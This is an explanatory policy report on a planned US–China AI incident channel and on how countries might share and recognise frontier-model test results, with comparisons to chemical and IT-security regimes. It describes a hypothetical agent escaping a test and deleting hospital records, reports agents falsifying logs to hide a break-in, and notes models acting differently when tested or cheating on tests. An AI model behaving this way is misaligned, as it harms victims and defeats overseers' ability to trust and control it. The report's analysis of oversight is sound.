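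Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the separate meeting of officials for 27 November. It named Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the chairs of the September session. By 4 December neither government was known to have announced that the meeting had taken place or what it had achieved. The governments met their deadline if the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the promised exchange, but they still published no rules for the channel.

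Linking AI to the trade talks means that senior negotiators who meet often can discuss it, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, as one did with the US–UK technology deal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

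### How a channel could help after a break-in

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to attack computers. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a hospital in Shanghai, where it deletes records that staff need to admit patients. Chinese investigators trace the connection to rented servers in Virginia.

The investigators can see where the connection came from and what the agent did. They would see much the same if a criminal or an American intelligence service had sent it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

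With a working channel, the response could go like this:

1. The company notices the escape, stops the agent and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
3. They send an alert to a named office in Beijing, with details that the Chinese can check.
4. Chinese technicians compare the details with the hospital's own records and ask questions.
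5. Chinese leaders decide whether to treat the break-in as an accident.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents before they could agree on when to alert each other. He also thought the planned channel would need its own technical staff.

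The threshold in the second step could be low or high. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the US government would not have to send an alert if an agent only copied the hospital's files. Triolo's threshold would produce more alerts, many about trivial incidents, but officials would get practice using the channel before an emergency.

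A message saying only that the break-in was an accident would prove very little, because an attacker would claim the same. Details would be more convincing, especially a list of other systems the agent entered without the Chinese noticing, because an attacker would rarely want to reveal those.

Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect a detailed warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. If a warning arrives, they should put the chance of an accident at about 89 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.9). If none arrives, they should put the chance of an attack at about 82 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.1). A channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, which could be dangerous if the US government is silent only because the company has not told it anything.

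### What the alert would have to contain

| Information | How it would help the Chinese side | Why the US might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses | Technicians can match them with the hospital's records | They reveal where the company runs its systems |
| The model and who was running it | It separates a company's test from a customer's crime or a state operation | The customer may be secret |
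| The agent's instructions | They show whether anyone ordered the break-in | They may reveal a test method |
| Systems entered and data copied | Staff can find and repair the damage | The list could support a claim for compensation |
| The software flaw the agent used | Other hospitals can close it | American systems may have the same flaw |
| Whether the agent has stopped, and how the company knows | Officials can judge whether to expect more damage | The company may have to admit that it does not know |

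Some of this could be wrong even if the US government is honest. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Chinese technicians would therefore want records from the company that owns the servers as well as from the AI developer.

The governments would also have to agree on how quickly to send the first alert. A complete account might take weeks, but the hospital would need the times, addresses and software flaw within hours, so it would make sense to send these first and the explanation later. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

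*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* shows that people on the Chinese side had noticed many of the same gaps. It was published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, and proposes that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, and what information to share. It also proposes consequences for a government that fails to report. These would be difficult to arrange, because the other government would first have to find out about the incident.

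The channel would work less well for open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, neither the developer nor the Chinese government would have the agent's logs or know who was running it. China could honestly say it had no information, but the United States could not easily tell whether China was refusing to help.

### Whether rivals should share their test methods

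Bessent's plan to exchange good practice makes sense for both countries because better tests could prevent some accidents, while a channel helps after they happen. When the US and UK institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If the developer had used a better test earlier, it could have strengthened the safeguards before publishing the weights, which would have benefited potential victims in America. China likewise has an interest in how American companies contain their agents during tests.

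*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian's three priorities did not include tests before release.

The objection is that a good test of a dangerous capability can also help to create it. A developer can use a set of automatically scored hacking tasks to train its model, having it attempt each task thousands of times and rewarding it for succeeding. Good elicitation methods can help a rival improve the performance of a model it already has. Biological questions written with classified knowledge may show which steps weapons experts consider hardest. A country's choice of cyber tasks may reveal which weaknesses worry it most.

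This objection is more serious between close competitors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Bessent himself argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

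The objection applies mainly to the test tasks and to detailed elicitation methods. Without revealing any test questions, the governments could tell each other how they isolate an agent during a test, how long before release they begin testing, and who can stop a launch. Isolation would be the best place to start, because it deals directly with the kind of accident the channel is for, and knowing how to confine an agent does little to help anyone build a more capable one.

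### What Chinese institutions test

China requires some tests that the United States does not. Companies must go through a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

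Many of these questions concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A model could pass and still be able to write code for a serious cyberattack, so American officials would learn little from the result about the dangers Bessent mentioned.

Other Chinese work is closer to that of the US and UK institutes. In February 2025 several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad much as a national AI institute would. That July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. The laboratory also published test results for Chinese and American models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication.

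Anyone, including American officials, can read these publications, but the two governments are not known to have exchanged unpublished results. China does not belong to the International Network, and it did not promise to share test results when it accepted the G20's Carolina Principles.

China would gain more than the United States from an exchange of test results, which gives the US government another reason to limit the talks to incidents and general practice. CAISI can download models from leading Chinese developers such as Moonshot and test them without asking the Chinese government, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's most capable models.

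## Late 2026: what countries would have to agree before sharing test results

By early December 2026, no government was known to have promised to accept another country's evaluation of a frontier model. Governments would have to settle several smaller matters before such a promise made sense. The table lists five steps, from least to most demanding. Countries can benefit from each step even if they never take the next one.

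| Step | What countries would have to agree | Who could agree it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What testers mean by words such as "evaluation" | The national AI institutes | A published list from the International Network |
| Shared test software | Which programs run the tests and record the results | Each institute for itself | Several testers use the same free tools |
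| Shared test sets and report formats | Which tasks to use, who may see them, and which facts must accompany a score | The institutes, with security agencies for secret tasks | Joint tests on mostly public tasks; advice on reports, but no required format |
| Common technical standards | A written procedure that an outsider can check | National standards bodies, working through international ones | Standards on vocabulary and management; a series on testing AI still in preparation |
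| Mutual recognition | That a test done properly in one country counts in another | Governments, sometimes with their parliaments | Nothing for frontier models |

### Terms and software

Countries already have more lists of terms than they need. ISO/IEC, the main international standards system for information technology, published one for AI in 2022, and US and EU officials began another in 2023. In July, the national institutes completed guidance that defines more than 20 terms, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It defines an evaluation as a set of tasks given to a model. In the US–EU list, an evaluation determines how far something meets specified criteria, so it needs a standard to judge against. The difference causes no problems if a report makes clear which meaning it uses.

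Test software has spread further because nobody has to negotiate over it. The British institute released its test software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use and change. A tester writes the tasks and scoring rule as a program, and Inspect gives the model the tasks, scores the answers and keeps a detailed log. Another laboratory can run the same program.

According to AISI, a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. These decisions are better evidence of quality than the institute's own praise, because both organisations had the skill to build something else. In June 2026 the institute published a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect, including how to isolate dangerous code and host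 very large models. Without it, a country starting an institute would have to work much of this out for itself.

Three institutes got different mathematics scores in 2024, partly because they used different programs to extract answers. Common software would probably have prevented that part of the gap, but testers could still choose different prompts or numbers of attempts. Even with identical settings, two institutes can get different results if they reach the model through different cloud providers, because a provider may run a compressed version that is cheaper to run but less capable.

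### Test sets and report formats

Sharing a private test set is much harder, because the partners have to decide who stores it, who may use it and who pays to replace it when it becomes too easy. The set also has to be large enough to split. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts on one part and reporting the score on another, so that testers do not tailor their prompts to the final questions. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks for the final score.

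With 100 tasks, that could leave only 22 for the final score. A result of 34 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, compared with nine for the full 100. The institutes acknowledge that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. Pooling tasks would therefore help small institutes a good deal.

A common report format would be easier to agree on. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian institute proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest could apply to governments too, since the US institute has a mandate to promote American technology as well as to test it.

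The Canadians also suggest giving three audiences different levels of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted governments could get more sensitive material, and the developer could get the full list of weaknesses. The US institute has published a report template. Network members are not required to use it, but the public repository planned under the Paris Call could start from a format like this.

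Governments have a more developed format for reporting harm that has already happened. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, chosen from an initial 88. Countries can collect the same information while keeping their own laws on how to respond. Incident reports would also help testers. If institutes had found a model poor at cyberattacks and three countries then reported that it had broken into computer systems, the institutes would have good reason to check their tests.

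The form does not settle when to send a report abroad. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed their own framework. The planned warning channel between the United States and China also lacks such criteria.

### What the standards bodies have finished

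A technical standard is more demanding than guidance because an auditor has to be able to check whether somebody followed it. ISO/IEC's AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The published standards include requirements for how organisations manage AI and for the bodies that audit those organisations. The committee was still working on its series on testing AI, its guidance on certification schemes and its list of data for incident reports. An auditor can therefore certify a company's procedures for managing AI, but has no finished ISO/IEC series for testing the AI itself.

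The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it can list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

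The standard EN 18286 changes very little for tests of frontier models. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything", but the standard covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or law enforcement. It could require a company to document its tests, and those documents might still not show a foreign government whether the tests were any good.

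The standards took longer to prepare than the EU had planned, and it mentioned the delay among its reasons for amending the AI Act in 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC had decided to skip the final vote on some drafts if the consultation went well, and to leave the remaining comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation only in May 2026. The national institutes completed their much less formal guidance about 20 months after founding the Network. For frontier models, countries will probably have to rely on guidance first and later turn the parts that last into standards.

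### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Governments have accepted one another's safety tests for chemicals since 1981, under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Tests for one new pesticide ingredient cost about €21.5 million, according to OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, so repeating them in every market would be very expensive. The system works like this:

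1. A company wants to know, for example, whether a new pesticide harms fish. Its laboratory follows the OECD's written guideline for that test.
2. The laboratory also follows the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which set quality requirements for the way it carries out and records studies.
3. National inspectors monitor the laboratory.
4. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit to evaluate the national inspection programme.
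5. A regulator in another country has to accept the data, but makes its own decision about the pesticide.

The fifth step is the most useful for AI. Countries agree to accept the data without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable, so after reading the same study, France could ban a pesticide that Japan allows. If a government refuses a study that followed the rules, the company can report this to the OECD.

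The 1981 decision legally binds OECD members. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have also joined it, but China has not. The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on surveys about how many tests countries would otherwise reject, and because the OECD was assessing its own work. But the programme costs only about €8 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the true savings were a tenth of the estimate.

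Before adopting a binding decision, the OECD's members began sharing information in 1971 about a few dangerous substances, such as mercury, and developed common test methods later in the decade. The OECD attributes the system's success partly to this gradual growth and to strong industry support. AI developers that sell worldwide have a similar reason to want fewer repeated tests, as Sam Altman's request at Evian for common testing standards suggests.

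### How countries recognise security certificates

The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to examine a product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other participants recognise the certificate. *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the CCUF, a forum of the rules' users, lists 28 participating countries, including India and all seven G7 countries but not China or Russia.

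Participants trust some kinds of test more than others. The rules set seven levels of assurance, each requiring a more thorough examination than the one below. Since 2014, countries have generally recognised certificates up to level 2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. They recognise certificates up to level 4 only if an approved international group has written a shared profile, which lists the security requirements for that type of product and how to check them. Without such a profile, a higher-level certificate is recognised abroad only at a lower level, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

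The limit is sensible because deeper examinations depend more on the tester's skill. National AI institutes could copy it by recognising each other's results on simple automated benchmarks first, and on red-teaming only after they had compared enough results to trust one another's judgement.

France and Germany have a smaller arrangement for certificates based on a fixed amount of testing time. This testing resembles pre-deployment testing of an AI model, which also has to end by a certain date. In the text published by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the participants plan to maintain trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence" through open discussion, and do not rely on a written method to settle every question.

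### What AI testing lacks

| Condition | Chemicals | IT security | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable methods | OECD test guidelines | Common rules and shared profiles | Agreed guidance for simple automated tests only |
| Inspected laboratories | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors review | National bodies check the laboratories' work | No international system of inspection |
| An unchanged product | The same substance has the same properties | The certificate covers a named version | The developer can change the model, its filters or its tools at any time |
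| Access for a second tester | Usually possible with a sample | The manufacturer can supply the product | The developer can refuse, and the US government has restricted access |

The lack of stable methods is most serious for the risks that worry governments most. The July guidance does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming, the interpretation of results, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether it helps a person do something dangerous, such as make a weapon. UK AISI says network members plan to work on agents next. This would help countries test for cyberattack risks, but a country worried about biological weapons would still lack a common method for measuring how much a model helps a beginner make one.

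Unlike a pesticide, which has the same effect on fish whether or not anyone is studying it, an AI model may behave differently if its instructions suggest that it is being tested. It may also cheat by finding the answers online or deleting part of the test. Testers can look for this in the logs, so a foreign government has good reason to ask whether anyone read them.

The lack of inspections would be the easiest gap to close. A French team could visit the US institute and watch its staff run a test on harmless tasks. Without seeing any secrets, the visitors could check whether the staff recorded the model's version, read the failed attempts and kept the final questions separate.

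### A cyber result on its way from Washington to Paris

Suppose the US institute tests an unreleased American model in March by giving it 60 tasks, each of which is to break into a copy of some banking software. With the safeguards off and ten attempts per task, the model solves 24, or 40 per cent. The institute sends this figure to France's banking supervisor, which has to decide whether to make banks repair their systems faster.

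The first problem is that the developer keeps training the model after the test and releases it in April under the same name. Criminals and banks in France then use a different version from the one the Americans tested, and it may be better or worse at cyberattacks. The supervisor needs an exact version number, and somebody has to repeat at least part of the test after release.

A lack of access to the model can cause the next failure. The 40 per cent result comes from a model without safeguards, so it is most relevant to an attacker who can get around them. An ordinary user might succeed at only 5 per cent of the tasks. The French institute, INESIA, would like to measure this difference, but it needs the model both with and without safeguards. The developer may not provide both versions, or the US government may object, as it did with the British institute in September.

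The result also depends on elicitation, which is how testers draw out what a model can do, including how many attempts they allow. If the model solves 12 of the 60 tasks on an average single attempt, the institute could have reported 20 per cent instead of 40 by scoring single attempts. A rich criminal group might allow a hundred attempts and get better results from the model than the institute did.

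Some tasks must also be kept secret because they rely on flaws that the banks have not yet repaired, so the Americans cannot send them to everyone who might want to check the result. Suppose six of the 60 tasks were faulty and nobody could have solved them. The correct score would be 24 out of 54 (44 per cent) instead of 24 out of 60 (40 per cent), but the French could not discover this from the total.

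Even if the result were completely reliable, no French or EU rule would require banks to act because a model reached 40 per cent on an American test. The supervisor could cite the result to warn banks or examine them more closely under its existing powers. It could not use the AI Act against the developer, because the European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that the strictest of those rules apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also consider test results when it classifies a model, but the Act sets no threshold score for cyberattack tests.

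The Americans could make three of these problems much smaller by attaching a page that lists the model's version, the state of its safeguards, and the number and length of attempts. Sharing sensitive details requires a trusted recipient. INESIA could examine them and give the supervisor a short judgement, much as the Canadian institute's levels of disclosure allow. Only the French and EU authorities can decide what legal effect a result should have.

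### Leaks, secret results and weak methods

Sceptics can argue that a common test would soon become useless, because sharing it more widely makes its questions more likely to leak into a model's training data. If each institute has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the test in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten institutes will leak it is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The Canadian institute's approach is to keep a large share of the questions private and compare a model's scores on the private and published ones. A model that scores 80 per cent on the published half and 55 per cent on an equally difficult private half has probably seen some of the published questions. This comparison does not stop tests from going out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's models completed the British institute's hardest simulated attack, which had taken five months to build. Such rapid ageing is a difficulty,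 but it also gives countries a reason to cooperate, because several of them could share the cost of replacing the tests.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An institute can describe how it built a biological test, who checked the questions and how well human experts did, and supply invented examples. This would help a partner judge the method, but the partner would have to trust the score. For a government without its own weapons experts, a description and a warning from a trusted institute would still be much better than the developer's word alone. A government that has such experts has more reason to insist on seeing the questions.

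Countries could also agree on a poor test and then find it hard to change. Developers would prepare for that specific test, and officials might ignore risks it did not measure. The Network's members recognise a related problem with automatic scoring, which can lead testers to measure whatever a computer can mark easily. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid formats could encourage developers to game them.

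Countries can reduce this danger by standardising only some parts of each test. They need the same scoring rules to compare answers, but it can be useful to let each tester look for better prompts, as long as the report describes them. They could also give each test an expiry date. The signatories of the Paris Call seem to accept that methods need regular revision, since they want ones that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", according to the Élysée.

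### Whether non-binding promises change anything

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto try to measure whether governments keep their summit promises. They select some commitments from each summit and collect public evidence of what every member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average these scores and can convert the result to a percentage, where −1 is 0 per cent and +1 is 100 per cent.

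If five of the G7's eight members, counting the EU, keep a promise fully, two keep it partly and one does nothing, the average is +0.5, or 75 per cent. If all eight keep it partly, the result is 50 per cent. These percentages are averages of broad grades and do not measure how much of a promise governments have carried out.

On AI, the clearest example of a promise that was easy to keep is the one G20 leaders made in New Delhi in 2023 to promote international cooperation and discussion. Raina and Batra's compliance report on that summit gave full marks to every member it assessed. The same method would probably reward the G7 for its leaders' 2026 request to "further discuss" AI in finance, which finance ministers could satisfy by meeting.

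A compliance score also depends on which commitments the researchers choose and how much activity they count as full compliance. They publish the evidence for each grade, so readers can check these decisions. But governments that publish more about their work are easier to credit, and a group can raise its average by promising less. A score also cannot show what a government would have done without the summit.

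Low ambition explains many of the disappointing results better than the lack of legal force does. The 2024 US–UK memorandum appears to have been non-binding, yet the two institutes carried out the joint tests it planned. The French and German certificate arrangement also uses mild language, with participants who "will endeavour" to keep their work comparable. Legal force matters more when a promise is hard to keep. A chemicals regulator has to accept a foreign study even if its own laboratories would like the work, which is one reason the OECD made its system for accepting such studies binding.

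Governments could begin with a non-binding promise that is easy to check. For example, they could agree that whenever one of their institutes tests a frontier model, it will tell the others within two weeks of the model's release which version it tested, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. After a year, anyone with access to the exchanges could count how often each institute had done so.
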